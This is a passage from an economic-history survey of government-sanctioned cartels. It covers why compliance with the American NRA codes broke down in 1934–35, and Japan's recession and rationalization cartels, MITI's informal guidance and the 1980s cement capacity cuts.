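4. The case then went to the national compliance director in Washington, who held a closed hearing. The firm could attend and answer the evidence, but officials were not supposed to reveal who had complained.
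5. A firm found in violation could still end the matter by signing a certificate that promised future compliance.
6. If it did not comply, Johnson's office sent a telegram ordering the owner to stop displaying the Blue Eagle and hand in all NRA insignia at the post office.
7. For a fine or an injunction, the NRA had to refer the case to the Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission. From the spring of 1934 a new Litigation Division reviewed such cases first.

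Theodore Rahutis, a restaurant owner in Gary, Indiana, was the first to receive the telegram, on 11 October 1933. Johnson ordered him to surrender his eagle for allegedly violating the wage and hour rules of the Reemployment Agreement. The story made national news, and Rahutis said he would act immediately to regain his standing. The emblem was meant to work this way, but cases like his were rare.

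Over the life of the program, the compliance offices received 155,102 complaints, about 110 for each member of staff. They referred 7,136, under 5 percent, to Washington, and 564 reached the courts, or roughly one in 275 of all complaints. Some complaints were presumably unfounded, and local offices could settle others without a formal sanction. Still, Taylor concludes that the vast majority led to nothing more than talks with local officials.

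Publicity sometimes prompted a burst of enforcement. On 28 February 1934 Cornelia Bryce Pinchot, the wife of Pennsylvania's governor, said that Blue Eagles were hanging in sweatshops in hundreds of the state's towns. The next day the NRA called for twelve firms to lose their eagles and referred eleven of the cases for legal action.

The promise of anonymity was also in doubt. Senator Gerald Nye claimed that "stool pigeons" inside the NRA told big companies when a small firm had complained about them, which would have given small firms good reason not to complain.

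The legal penalties were larger than those most violators faced. Breaking a code was a misdemeanor with a fine of up to $500 per offense, and each day of a continuing violation was a separate offense. Taylor and Klein calculate that $500 would have paid for 1,250 hours of work at 40 cents an hour. The fine was the Act's only penalty for breaking a code itself. Its prison term of up to six months applied to breaking the president's own rules and regulations, or to operating without a license where the president required one. Taylor and Klein nevertheless list prison as a penalty for code violations, and Roosevelt threatened it in October 1933. Federal prosecutors could also ask a court to order a firm to comply.

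### Policing wages and policing prices

State offices had separate directors for labor rules and trade practices, and their jobs were rather different. An underpaid worker knew about the violation, had a reason to report it and might be able to prove it from a pay packet, but might still say nothing for fear of dismissal. The remedy was straightforward, since compliance boards usually required the employer to pay the missing wages before closing the case.

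A buyer who received a secret discount benefited from it and had little reason to report it. Competitors had to discover it themselves, which is why the price lists and reports mattered so much. A ban on selling below cost was even harder to apply, because officials first had to decide what a product cost to make and whether the seller was only matching someone else's price.

Even a known violation could be hard to punish. In 1934 a federal prosecutor tried to charge 62 hardwood manufacturers with selling between 30 and 50 million feet of lumber to the Fisher Body Corporation at prices below the code's minimum. Lawyers for 600 lumbermen asked a federal judge to stop him. TIME's *Judiciary* column reported that the judge's reasoning, if higher courts upheld it, would "take the stuffing out of" every minimum price clause in the codes. The sale fits Stigler's prediction that cartel members cut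 prices for large buyers first, although so many firms took part that it looks more like open defiance than secret cheating.

### The Belcher case

William Belcher owned sawmills in Centerville, Plantersville and other Alabama towns. In August 1934 a federal grand jury indicted him for paying workers less than 24 cents an hour and working them more than 40 hours a week, in violation of the lumber code. He probably did break the code, since TIME later wrote that he had deliberately refused to obey it. His lawyer filed a demurrer, a plea that the charge fails in law even if the facts are true.

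TIME's *Judiciary* column reported that William Grubb, a federal judge in Birmingham, agreed and held the Act unconstitutional. According to the Associated Press' *U. S. Requests NRA Ruling in High Court*, Grubb found that the Act exceeded the powers of Congress and unlawfully delegated lawmaking power to the president. In January 1935 the Justice Department appealed directly to the Supreme Court. The case looked like the one that would settle whether the codes were valid.

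The government, which did not want a ruling on the Act, then asked the Supreme Court to dismiss its own appeal, and the court did so on 1 April 1935. Belcher wanted a ruling even though he was under indictment, and the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cases Disposed of Without Consideration by the Court* (1935) shows that his lawyer opposed the motion.

The Lumber Code Authority also wanted a ruling, and in a motion printed in *LCA Opposes Dismissal of Belcher Case in U. S. Supreme Court*, it asked to be heard against the dismissal. It argued that the government had in effect declared the lumber code illegal, apparently because the code left some decisions to industry representatives, although the NRA had the final say. It added that the attorney general had publicly called the code unenforceable. It said that loyal firms had been "desperately holding on" against competition from violators while they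 waited for the decision, and that the code was now almost completely wrecked. The authority warned that without enforcement, the code would become a code of unfair competition that rewarded violators at the expense of everyone who complied.

The code authority had an interest in making the damage sound severe, since its powers depended on the code. But TIME's *Recovery* column also reported that the dismissal had demoralized NRA staff and set off many petty violations across the country. The compliance condition would predict this. The dismissal left the wage rules and the Act's fines unchanged, but it gave firms a reason to doubt that anyone would collect the fines or that the codes would last. The administration soon chose another test case, against the Schechter Poultry Corporation in New York.

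### Schechter Poultry

By May 1935 the Act was close to expiring. The House of Representatives had voted to extend it for two years, but the Senate wanted a weaker version that would last only until April 1936. The Supreme Court ended the debate on 27 May, when it unanimously struck down the code system in *Schechter Poultry Corp. v. United States* on two grounds, which VCU Libraries' *National Industrial Recovery Act (1933)* summarizes.

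The court held, first, that Congress had improperly delegated its constitutional lawmaking power to the executive. Under the Act, trade groups wrote rules on almost any aspect of their business, and the president's approval turned those rules into law. This objection applied to every code, however sensible its contents.

The court's second ground was that Congress may regulate trade between states but not within one, and the provisions of the poultry code at issue did not regulate interstate commerce. On this reasoning, a code for an industry that shipped goods across the country might have survived, but codes for local businesses such as restaurants and dry cleaners would probably have been struck down. Judge Grubb had relied on much the same two objections in Belcher's case.

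The government stopped enforcing the codes at once and withdrew more than 400 cases that were pending in the federal courts. In his *Statement on the Dismissal of Cases Following Supreme Court Decision on N.R.A*, Roosevelt said the government would also have to drop a large number of cases from every state that had not yet reached a court. The NRA had no codes to enforce but continued to exist until an executive order abolished it on 1 January 1936, according to the National Archives' *Guide to Federal Records*.

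## Why compliance with the recovery codes broke down

The Schechter ruling ended the codes in May 1935, but by then many firms had been breaking them for a year. Historians call the wave of violations in the spring of 1934 the "compliance crisis". The fine for breaking a code was the same as it had been the previous autumn, when most firms seemed to be complying, so something else must have changed.

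### How violations spread

Some employers cheated from the start. Taylor notes that in August 1933 the NRA's New York committee was receiving hundreds of complaints, but 148,813 employers in the city had signed the blanket agreement by then.

*Deconstructing the Monolith* (Taylor 2019), a book on the program, draws on the regular reports that NRA offices sent to Washington. In September 1933 the Chicago director wrote that the program was already losing support because violators were not punished. By late October the Louisville director reported that some large firms were thinking of giving up their Blue Eagles to match competitors that had none. The Detroit office was more optimistic, reporting that publicity about the first Blue Eagle removals had an excellent effect and that employers made to pay back wages concluded that "either the law has teeth or it is the right thing to do". Its reports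 did not turn pessimistic until March 1934.

Some local complaint boards gave up before that. The board in Lincoln, Nebraska, resigned in December 1933 because it had sent several cases to Washington and nothing had happened. It estimated that only 30 percent of the city's firms were complying, although almost all of them displayed the eagle. The board in Lowell, Massachusetts, resigned ten days later for much the same reason, and both resignations made national news.

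Complaints then rose sharply. State offices received about 3,000 labor complaints in the two weeks before 3 March 1934, 4,500 in the next two weeks and 5,400 in the first two weeks of April. Complaints about trade practices doubled over the same period, from 530 to 1,080.

These figures probably exaggerate how suddenly firms changed their behavior. Half of the basic codes came into force only after 10 February 1934, so firms had many more rules to break that spring. Workers and competitors could also complain to new state offices. Average pay and hours in manufacturing showed no sign of a collapse in compliance. In April 1934 the average hourly wage rose from 56 to 58 cents, and the average working week fell from 36.4 to 35.8 hours.

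Accounts of individual industries are better evidence of a breakdown. David Mason, the executive officer of the Lumber Code Authority, wrote that the lumber code had worked for many months, mainly because firms feared the consequences of breaking it. A few firms then broke it without being punished, became "more brazen and outspoken", and encouraged their neighbors to do the same. By June 1934, in Mason's account, the code was practically ineffective. The authority therefore seems to have exaggerated when it claimed in April 1935 that the dismissal of the Belcher case had wrecked the code.

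The head of the macaroni code, G. G. Hoskins, spent much of 1934 asking officials to prosecute large firms that he accused of breaking the code's price rules. NRA departments gave him conflicting opinions on whether those rules were legal. In January 1935 Hoskins wrote that his members had come to believe that all promises of enforcement were false.

In Washington, the Liberty Baking Company sold bread for five cents a loaf when the code price was six. An official of the baking code warned in November 1934 that the bakery's competitors were about to cut their prices too. The owner promised to comply, but an undercover buyer paid six cents, stayed in the shop and saw the next customer pay five. The NRA ordered the bakery to give up its Blue Eagle, but the emblem was still on display a week later. The owner sold the business before government lawyers began their investigation, and the lawyers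 dropped the case.

### Fear of losing the Blue Eagle

Taylor and Klein argue that firms obeyed the codes in 1933 because they overestimated the chance that the government would punish violators and that customers would boycott them. In their account, firms corrected this mistake and began to cheat as they saw others get away with it.

Their model is a version of the compliance condition used earlier. A firm keeps to its code if

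θ₁B + θ₂F ≥ G + γ

where B is the business it expects to lose without a Blue Eagle, F the fine or prison term, and θ₁ and θ₂ the chances it sees of suffering each. G is the extra profit from cheating on the cartel's terms, and γ is the cost of complying, mainly higher wages. An ordinary cartel does not have to cover γ, so the codes needed stronger enforcement than a simple price agreement would have.

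In Taylor's example with two firms, each earns about $1,010 before compliance costs if both keep to the cartel's terms. A firm that cheats alone earns $1,140, so G, the extra profit from cheating, is $130. If compliance costs $70, cheating saves that too, for a total gain of $200. If losing the eagle would cost $500 in sales and the owner ignores the fine, an owner who sees an even chance of losing the eagle expects to lose $250 by cheating, and so complies. In practice, the NRA removed 2,914 eagles, or about one for every 13 alleged violations that its offices failed to resolve. At those odds, the expected loss is about $38, well below the $200 gain, so the owner cheats.

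The same model explains why cheating could spread slowly at first. When a firm loses its eagle, its compliant competitors pick up some of the boycotted business, so they have a reason to keep complying instead of matching its prices. That reward disappears if the violator keeps its eagle. The owners who think punishment is least likely cheat first, and each unpunished violation makes the others think punishment is less likely.

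Nobody surveyed business owners about their expectations, so Taylor and Klein expanded Taylor's count of eagles in newspaper advertisements. They assumed that complying firms printed the emblem when they thought customers cared. For each Thursday from August 1933 to June 1935, they checked the first 25 advertisements in each of eight daily newspapers. The share with an eagle peaked at 44 percent in the autumn of 1933, then fell to about 22 percent by January 1934 and around 5 percent by January 1935.

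The decline was uneven. In the New York Times the share fell from 34 percent in September 1933 to 13 percent in December, while in the Chicago Tribune it was still 56 percent that December. The share fell partly because firms stopped using the eagle, not only because different firms were advertising. Fanny Farmer Candies, for example, used the eagle regularly in the Christian Science Monitor until 29 March 1934 and then stopped. Of seven companies tracked in that newspaper, five removed the eagle from an advertisement they were already running.

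Taylor and Klein then compared this measure with monthly output in 66 industries and real hourly earnings in 30 of them, from January 1927 to December 1937. Lower output growth would suggest that a cartel was working, and higher earnings would suggest that firms were following the wage rules. The regressions control for the money supply, government spending and revenue, a time trend, permanent differences between industries, and how far each industry's output was below its late-1920s peak. The table gives the estimated effects in percentage points of monthly growth.

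| | Output | Real hourly earnings |
|---|---|---|
| **Without the Blue Eagle measure** | | |
| From July 1933 until the industry's code | −1.2 | +2.7 |
| Months under the code | −0.6 | +0.1 (not significant) |
| **With the Blue Eagle measure** | | |
| From July 1933 until the industry's code | +1.9 | +1.9 |
| Months under the code | +1.4 | −0.4 |
| For every 10 percent of advertisements with an eagle | −1.3 | +0.3 |

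The lower half of the table implies that a code's effect depended on the eagle's popularity. When 40 percent of advertisements carried the eagle, a code lowered an industry's monthly output growth by about 3.8 points and raised its earnings growth by about 0.9 points. When 5 percent did, a code raised output growth by about 0.7 points and lowered earnings growth by about 0.2 points, so it no longer had its intended effect.

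These results fit the theory but do not prove it. Taylor and Klein acknowledge that the causation could run the other way, since an emblem is worth less to honest firms when violators also display it. They had too few months of data to test which came first. The eagle was also most popular in the months when employers first raised wages and shortened hours. Wage growth would have slowed after that even if every firm had obeyed, because most of the increase would have come at the start.

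Taylor's book partly deals with this by accounting separately for August and September 1933, when most firms adopted the blanket agreement. In a smaller set of industries, each additional 10 percent of advertisements with an eagle was associated with output growth about 0.9 points lower, wage growth 0.2 points higher and growth in hours 0.7 points lower. The share of advertisements with an eagle had no detectable relation to prices. This fits poorly with the theory, because higher prices were one of the main benefits the codes offered employers.

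The complaints give mixed support. Trade-practice complaints were more common when fewer advertisements carried the eagle, with a correlation of −0.61 in Taylor and Klein's article and −0.68 in Taylor's book. But the correlation for labor complaints was only −0.09 and not statistically significant. Shoppers were presumably punishing low wages, if anything, so labor complaints should show the stronger relationship. Fear of dismissal may have hidden this relationship by keeping workers from complaining, since Roosevelt did not forbid employers to dismiss workers for complaining until May 1934.

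Direct evidence also indicates that customers lost interest in the emblem. In May 1934 officials in Washington asked the Chicago office whether the public preferred businesses with a Blue Eagle, and the office answered "No." A dry cleaner in Santa Clara County, California, lost his eagle that spring, cut the price of cleaning and pressing a suit to 29 cents, and got much more business.

### How much compliance survived

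Taylor tested whether the codes stopped working altogether, as the word "crisis" suggests, by estimating their effects separately for the months up to March 1934 and the months after. The figures are again in percentage points of monthly growth and cover 15 to 38 industries, depending on the measure.

| | Under a code, up to March 1934 | Under a code, from April 1934 |
|---|---|---|
| Output | −0.9 | −0.8 |
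| Prices | +0.3 | +0.2 |
| Hourly wages | +1.8 | +0.6 |
| Hours worked | −2.1 | −0.8 |

Taylor concludes that compliance weakened considerably but did not disappear. Part of the apparently large change in wages and hours may only reflect that firms had already made the required adjustments. The output figures are harder to reconcile with a general collapse in compliance, because the estimated effect on output was almost the same after March 1934 as before.

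Whether firms complied matters to the dispute over whether the codes slowed recovery from the Depression, since rules that firms ignored could not have done much harm. The historian Donald Brand argued that weak enforcement left the codes with little effect. The economist Michael Weinstein estimated that they raised prices by about 14 percent a year and reduced national output. An early study by Taylor, in *Cartels or Fair Competition?* (1999), found no significant effect on either durable goods output or prices. But it treated the program's two years as a single period, so averaging could have hidden any effect in the early months.

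### Which codes held

The codes varied so much that averages obscure large differences between them. The yarn code was two pages long and regulated little except wages, hours and union rights. The cement code was 24 pages long, required five days' notice of a price change, and included a plan for dividing the available business among firms.

*Cartel Code Attributes and Cartel Performance* (Taylor, 2007) used monthly output in 66 industries to find out which code provisions mattered. Industries with more complex codes reduced output more than those with simple ones. The most effective provisions were production quotas, limits on new capacity, and requirements to file data with a central board. But the filing requirements worked only until the spring of 1934. Reporting makes violations easier to detect, but this does not deter firms that no longer expect to be penalized.

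The physical limits may have lasted longer because breaking them, for example by building a new furnace, was slower, more expensive and easier to see than cutting a price. The complaint records are consistent with this. Offices recorded 5,454 violations of the rules against selling below cost, but only 99 of the limits on machine and plant hours and 84 of production controls such as quotas. Fewer industries had these limits and controls, so the counts are not violation rates. Still, 91 codes contained production quotas, so there was less than one recorded violation per code on average.

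*Cartel Attributes and Cartel Performance* (Schuldt and Taylor, 2018) found that industries that had a trade association before the codes were also more successful in reducing output or raising prices than industries that did not. An existing association could have helped members write workable rules and watch each other, but industries that had managed to form one may have found cooperation easier anyway.

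The cement industry had a trade association, the Cement Institute, from 1929. *Cementing the case for collusion under the National Recovery Administration* (Chicu, Vickers and Ziebarth, 2013) studies individual cement plants using data for 1929, 1931, 1933 and 1935. Cement is heavy and expensive to ship, so a plant competes mainly with its neighbors. If they compete hard, a neighbor's costs affect the price the plant can charge, because those costs determine how low a price the neighbor can charge. If the plants collude, that link should weaken. In these data, a neighbor's costs affected a plant's price before the Act but not after it, which is good evidence that the cement code changed behavior.

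But cement is a poor guide to the typical industry. *Multi-market contact and competition* (Chicu and Ziebarth, 2013) found that cement companies charged higher prices where they met the same rivals in several markets, which suggests they could restrain competition without a formal agreement. A code might only have had to strengthen habits these companies already had.

The macaroni code is a harder test because its head, Hoskins, thought it had failed. Vickers and Ziebarth (2014), in *Did the National Industrial Recovery Act Foster Collusion?*, used plant records from the Census of Manufactures and found no change in the margin between prices and costs. But prices responded less to costs, varied less between plants, and changed less over time, all of which suggest more coordination. Large firms may have been cheating, as Hoskins believed, while the code still influenced how most plants set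 their prices. The census figures are too infrequent to show whether this influence faded after the spring of 1934.

Economists who compared margins across many industries disagreed about whether the codes had any effect. Alexander (1994), in *The Impact of the National Industrial Recovery Act on Cartel Formation*, looked for the level of concentration (the share of sales made by an industry's few largest firms) at which firms could sustain collusion. She found a threshold of 60 percent in 1933, none in 1935, and one of 38 percent in 1937. This would make sense if the codes had temporarily made collusion possible even in industries with many small firms, and if some of those industries continued to collude afterward.

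Krepps (1997), in *Another Look At The Impact Of The National Industrial Recovery Act*, replied that the shift disappears when the same industries are compared in every year. He also compared industries with and without codes and found that the codes had no effect on margins, which he attributed to unenforceable trade-practice rules. However, Taylor and Klein report that he found industries with open price filing raised their margins much more than those without it.

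Krepps's objection is serious, because a threshold that depends on which industries are in the sample is weak evidence. But unchanged margins do not mean that firms ignored their codes. The codes raised wages as well as prices, so a firm that obeyed every rule could have the same margin as before.

### Rival explanations

Weak punishment is the explanation with the most direct support. Officials in Louisville, Chicago and San Francisco all criticized it before complaints surged, and a 1937 government study found that compliance broke down in the industries and areas where violators had gone unpunished. But enforcement did not weaken in 1934. The NRA's new Litigation Division had filed 201 cases in 35 states by June. Its chief lawyer, Blackwell Smith, told his staff in April to use "threats" and "tricks" against well-known local violators so that firms would think punishment was common. Taylor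 and Klein argue that if enforcement was increasing while complaints rose, firms must have already stopped believing that violators would be punished, and the timing supports this.

Employers may also have lost faith in the program. Those who no longer believed that higher wages would revive demand had less reason to comply, whatever the risk of punishment. They would probably have dropped the eagle from their advertisements too, so Taylor and Klein's measure cannot distinguish disappointment with the program from a declining fear of boycotts.

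Cost differences are better at explaining which firms cheated than when they did. *Failed Cooperation in Heterogeneous Industries Under the National Recovery Administration* (Alexander 1997) combines the macaroni case with a formal model and census data. Alexander argues that the NRA let majorities of small, high-cost firms write codes for industries with very different producers. The high-cost firms expected the government to enforce the rules, and when it did not, the low-cost firms went back to competing on price. To approximate cost differences, she used the change in the average size of an industry's plants between 1929 and 1933. Industries where this measure indicated larger cost differences did less well in profits and margins between 1933 and 1935. She called this test "very rough", and plant size could have changed for many reasons in those years.

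Taylor found that most of the violators that came to the Litigation Division's attention were small firms. This seems to contradict Alexander, but the codes could push both small firms and efficient ones to cheat. A minimum wage was hardest on small firms that relied on cheap labor, while a minimum price kept efficient firms from winning sales by charging less. These differences in cost already existed in the autumn of 1933, when compliance was much better, so they help explain the breakdown in 1934 only in combination with a change in expected enforcement, which Alexander's argument also includes.

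The number of rules is a less convincing explanation for the crisis. Taylor found no sign that the crisis was worse in industries with codes of 20 pages or more, where the codes had worked best. Complexity did slow enforcement, however. Supreme Instruments, a Mississippi company with 150 employees, told the NRA that it belonged under the scientific apparatus code, which allowed a 40-hour week for $15, and not the electrical manufacturing code, which allowed only 36 hours for the same pay. The NRA pursued the company for almost a year and took away its eagle before the NRA's lawyers decided that the company was probably right.

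Doubts about the Act's legality were one cause of weak punishment, so the effects of the two are difficult to separate. In December 1933 Smith asked the Justice Department to delay the Belcher case for several months because losing it could have destroyed the whole program. The NRA's lawyers also tried to choose sympathetic judges. In constitutional cases that reached the district courts, 80 percent of Democratic judges ruled for the NRA and 71 percent of Republican judges ruled against it. The government's most damaging retreat, the dismissal of Belcher in April 1935, cannot have caused the surge in complaints, which came a year earlier, but it may have ended any chance the NRA had of winning firms back.

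Recovering demand could have contributed too, because a firm gains more by undercutting its rivals when there are more customers to win. Taylor and Klein write that the gain from cheating falls as demand rises, but the two-firm example gives the opposite result. If the highest price any buyer would pay rises from $100 to $120 and nothing else changes, the gain from cheating grows from about $130 to about $190. Interest rates probably did not contribute. They fell slightly between July 1933 and April 1934 while prices rose by about 7 percent, which should have made firms care more about future profits. Taylor and Klein adjust for each industry's unused capacity, which removes some of the influence of demand from their estimates, but returning customers could still have given firms a stronger reason to cheat in the same months that the eagle was disappearing from the newspapers.

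## Japan's authorized recession and rationalization cartels

Japan's government also turned to cartels in the Depression, passing a law two years before the American recovery codes. The US occupation banned cartels after the Second World War. After the occupation ended, Japan made so many exceptions to the ban that it had 1,079 legal cartels in 1966. Most were agreements among small businesses or exporters. Only a few were recession cartels, which let a struggling industry temporarily limit output or prices, or rationalization cartels, which let firms cooperate to cut costs.

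### The 1931 law and the postwar ban

The Major Industries Control Law of 1931 applied to industries that the responsible ministry selected. Firms had to report an agreement on output, prices, joint selling or similar matters if it covered more than half of the firms in the industry. Once a cartel had two-thirds support, the government could order nonmembers to follow the cartel's rules. Accounts differ on whether this meant two-thirds of the cartel's members or of all firms in the industry. Shinji Yoshino, who designed the law, told critics in parliament that registration and the threat of disclosure would deter abuse.

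In *Policy transfer and its limits*, a history of Japanese cartel registration, Ohata and Kurosawa doubt that the law changed much beyond the treatment of firms outside the cartels. The law eventually covered 24 industries, but every cartel the government authorized, except the one in cement, had already been influential.

*The Japanese Depression in the Interwar Period* (Saijo 2008) attributes a much larger effect to government support for cartels. Japanese output in the mid-1930s was well below what productivity growth would have predicted, and Saijo estimates that higher markups (the gap between prices and costs) explain 60 to 70 percent of the shortfall. But Saijo inferred the markups from low wages and treated all of manufacturing and mining as cartelized, so anything else that held wages down would also look like an effect of cartels. Saijo cites more direct evidence from an earlier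 study, which found that the prices of cartel goods moved with other industrial prices until 1932 but were 12 percent higher than industrial prices overall by 1936.

During the war the government turned the cartels into "control associations" that rationed materials. The US occupation authorities then repeatedly rejected Japanese drafts of a new competition law before pushing through the Antimonopoly Act of 1947. It prohibited almost every agreement that restricted competition, including spoken and nonbinding ones, and was stricter than American law. A new agency, the Japan Fair Trade Commission (JFTC), enforced it. In 1953, a year after the occupation ended, parliament amended the Act to allow recession and rationalization cartels.

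### How a cartel got approval

Yoshikawa's *Fair Trade Commission vs. MITI* (1983) sets out the legal tests for a recession cartel. Producers could form one if the price of their product had fallen below its average cost of production, most of them would have difficulty staying in business, and they could not solve the problem by cutting their own costs. They could then agree to limit output, sales, the use of their plants or, less often, prices.

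Firms could form a rationalization cartel even without a slump if they showed that cooperation was especially necessary to improve technology or quality, reduce costs or raise efficiency. They could agree on which technologies to use or which products to make, share certain facilities, or buy scrap and by-products together. For example, eight steelmakers formed a cartel in 1955 to control the price and quantity of the scrap they bought for their blast furnaces. The JFTC had renewed it 13 times by 1972.

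For both types, the producers or their trade association applied to the JFTC and had to report their plans in detail. The JFTC often published the reason for its approval, the products and restrictions involved, the period, and the names of the firms. Other companies, including outsiders, could file a complaint, and the JFTC would then hold a public hearing. Officials and customers learned from this procedure what the members had agreed, but the procedure alone did not show whether the members kept to the agreement.

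Recession cartels were usually approved for short periods. Iyori (1973), in *Cartel and Concentration Trend in Japan*, lists all 39 cartels the JFTC had approved by January 1973. Thirty had a total term of a year or less, even though 25 received at least one renewal. The shortest, for hardboard, lasted three and a half months, and the longest, for flax and ramie yarn, lasted five and a half years.

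Members of recession and rationalization cartels had little protection from outsiders. The Antimonopoly Act did not let the cartels try to eliminate outsiders, so an outsider could expand while members cut their output. This was a big change from 1931, when the main purpose of authorization was to control outsiders.

Cartels could often get more help under special laws for particular industries or purposes. Parliament passed the first of these in 1952, for small businesses and exporters. At the peak there were more than 30, and about half allowed some control over firms outside the cartel. Firms usually applied to the ministry in charge of their industry, which had to tell the JFTC. Ohata and Kurosawa report that two-thirds of the laws required the JFTC's consent, and in those cases the JFTC could order changes to an agreement or prohibit it. Yoshikawa notes that under many of the others,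 the ministry only had to consult or notify the JFTC.

### How many cartels there were

Japan had 976 legal cartels on 31 March 1972. Iyori counts 776 among small and medium-sized businesses and 177 among exporters, which leaves only 23 of all other kinds. These figures exclude about 20,000 small-business cooperatives, whose activities the government did not supervise directly.

Of the 604 cartels under one small-business law, 334 had existed for more than five years. All 123 cartels under a law covering barbers, laundries and similar businesses had also existed that long. Some export cartels existed because importing countries had asked Japan to restrain its sales.

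The number of recession cartels rose and fell with the economy. The table also shows how often ministries informally "recommended" that an industry cut its output.

| Year | Recession cartels | Recommended output cuts |
|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 6 | 33 |
| 1962 | 2 | 12 |
| 1965 | 18 | 1 |
| 1972 | 13 | 0 |

The total fell from 39 in 1958 to 19 in 1965, because industries that would once have received an informal recommendation now had to apply for a recession cartel. Without the second column, the JFTC would appear to have become much more lenient by 1965.

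Yoshikawa gives much larger totals for 1953 to March 1982, with 265 cartels under the Antimonopoly Act and 19,762 under other laws. These totals probably count a cartel once for each year it was in force, but they still show that firms used the other laws far more often.

The totals are a poor guide to economic importance because they count a cartel of barbers the same as a cartel of steelmakers. A JFTC survey of manufacturing in 1963 is more useful because it measured the goods involved. It found that legal cartels and the main recommended output cuts affected 19 percent of product types and 28 percent of shipments by value. In textiles, they affected 78 percent of output by value.

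### Why the ministry preferred informal guidance

The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI), which oversaw most manufacturing, recommended most of the cuts. These recommendations were a form of administrative guidance, the Japanese term for a ministry's informal requests to firms, which have no direct legal force. Ministries used guidance for many purposes, but here it let firms restrict output together without applying for authorization to form a cartel.

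In 1952, when the price of cotton yarn was falling, MITI made its first postwar recommendation that an industry cut production. It recommended that the major spinning mills together produce no more than 150,000 bales a month and suggested a maximum for each mill. No law required the mills to comply, but MITI controlled imports of raw cotton and announced that it would reduce the import quota of any mill that ignored the recommendation. All the mills cut production, and the price soon stabilized.

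The threat suited the offense because a mill needed more cotton to gain by producing more, and MITI could respond by giving it less. In the earlier compliance condition, this cut was a large penalty F that MITI could impose without a court.

Guidance was also faster than a formal application and did not require MITI to prove that prices were below average cost. MITI officials feared that the JFTC would interpret the legal tests so strictly that few cartels would pass. The JFTC had accepted the 1953 exceptions reluctantly. Many senior MITI officials had worked in the prewar ministry, and they saw "excessive competition" as a problem for the government to solve and the Antimonopoly Act as an obstacle.

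MITI argued that firms following its guidance were responding to a government recommendation, so they had not formed a cartel. The JFTC thought this argument undermined both the Act and its own authority. The facts often supported the JFTC, since in most of the well-known cases the firms or their trade association had asked MITI to act. According to Yoshikawa, firms usually wanted guidance to form a cartel, but also worried that the ministry would treat them badly later if they refused it.

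Guidance left few official records, so it is harder to establish what firms had to report. Ohata and Kurosawa think MITI knew a great deal about each case. MITI needed data to justify its actions to the JFTC, and firms had reason to cooperate because they wanted help against outsiders and protection from prosecution.

MITI lost its strongest means of enforcement in the 1960s, when Japan opened up its trade and the ministry could no longer ration foreign currency. In 1964 it agreed with the JFTC that industries would generally use recession cartels instead. A dispute over steel output in 1965 showed that the change was not immediate or complete. In 1975 MITI began publishing quarterly demand forecasts for certain products and encouraging firms to reduce output voluntarily. This was weaker than assigning each firm a maximum output, but it could still help firms coordinate. By then, the prosecution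 of oil companies had made it riskier for firms to rely on informal approval.

Legal cartels became less common in the 1980s and 1990s as the United States complained about Japan's lenient policy and Japanese voters lost confidence in the bureaucracy. The last rationalization cartel dates from 1982 and the last recession cartel from 1989. Parliament abolished or amended about 20 of the special laws in 1997 and repealed the two 1953 exceptions in 1999. A few exemptions survived, mostly in insurance and transport.

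### Cement's capacity program

Researchers disagree about how much this intervention achieved. Weinstein (1993), in *Administrative Guidance and Cartels in Japan (1957-1988)*, asked whether MITI coordinated Japanese industry, and returned to the subject in *Evaluating Administrative Guidance and Cartels in Japan (1957-1988)* (1995). Miwa and Ramseyer object to the common description of Japanese policy as "market conforming", because a policy that doesn't change market outcomes has no effect. Similarly, if firms requested guidance themselves and would have cut production anyway, their compliance is not evidence that MITI influenced them.

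Cement is a better test because the industry had failed for a decade to fix its excess capacity without the government. Demand fell after the 1973 oil crisis, but companies kept their kilns, the furnaces that make clinker, the main ingredient of cement. By the late 1970s they were using less than 70 percent of their capacity, and sometimes less than 60 percent.

According to *Excess Capacity and Effectiveness of Policy Interventions* (Okazaki, Onishi and Wakamori, 2018), the JFTC approved three recession cartels, in 1975–76, 1977 and 1983, which lasted from just under three months to just over six. Prices rose temporarily, but the firms did not close plants.

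Okazaki and colleagues suggest that each firm was waiting for the others to close their kilns. When a company scraps a kiln, its rivals can take over some of its customers without giving up any capacity. Consistent with this, firms tended to cut less capacity in the year after their rivals had cut more. Firms might also have kept unused capacity if it lowered production costs, but it did not seem to.

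MITI's solution was to have them all cut at once. The industry applied in August 1983 under a special law for depressed industries, and MITI announced a plan a year later. On 31 January 1985 it instructed the firms to form a cartel. The two rounds of cuts were as follows:

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Period | January 1985 to March 1986 | December 1988 to March 1991 |
| Capacity before the cuts | 129 million tons | 98 million tons |
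| Target reduction | 30 million tons | 10.7 million tons |
| Part of the reduction still in use | 5 million tons | 10.7 million tons |

The firms negotiated their shares of the first cut with MITI. Chichibu Cement gave up 46 percent of its capacity and Onoda Cement 36 percent, while Ube Kosan gave up only 3 percent. In the second round, Ube made the largest cut of any company and Chichibu made none.

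Payments between the companies made the uneven cuts easier to accept. Under the terms that Okazaki and colleagues reproduce, a firm received 50 yen per ton of annual capacity it scrapped if the kiln was idle, and 100 yen if it was operating. Scrapping an idle kiln that could make 100 tons an hour therefore earned 36 million yen, based on 7,200 hours a year. All the firms funded these payments through their trade association, and those with larger shares of recent production and of the capacity left after the cuts paid more.

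The agreement also included reporting, audits, and charges for any firm that scrapped less than its share. These measures affected almost every part of the compliance condition. Audits made detection more likely, the charges added a penalty, and the payments reduced what a firm could gain by keeping a kiln.

Companies completed both rounds on schedule, but the second was badly timed because construction was booming. By 1991 the industry was short of capacity and had to export less and import more. The firms asked MITI to cancel their obligations, and it agreed that May.

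### Why capacity was easier to check than price

Cement kilns, like the furnaces that the American steel code restricted, are hard to hide and slow to replace. An industry yearbook published the number and size of the kilns at each plant, so a company could check a rival's claims against public figures, which it could not do for secret discounts. Cement technology was simple and changing slowly, which helped officials judge the plants.

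This may be one reason why legal cartels rarely fixed prices. Only four of the 39 recession cartels in Iyori's list did so. In the 1963 survey, agreements for the domestic market contained 158 limits on facilities and 119 on quantities, but only ten on prices. Officials may also have disliked approving price agreements because consumers would object.

Limits on capacity are easier to verify but do less to restrict output, at least while plants have spare capacity. Most of the kilns that firms scrapped in the first round were already idle. Even in the second round, producers could move production to their remaining plants and serve the same customers.

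### Did cement customers pay for the cuts?

Okazaki and colleagues conclude that the program removed excess capacity without hurting consumers or causing firms to scrap the wrong plants. The evidence that plants became busier is fairly good. During the second round, the share of capacity in use at the average plant rose by about 6 to 15 percentage points, depending on the calculation, though the boom may have caused some of this increase.

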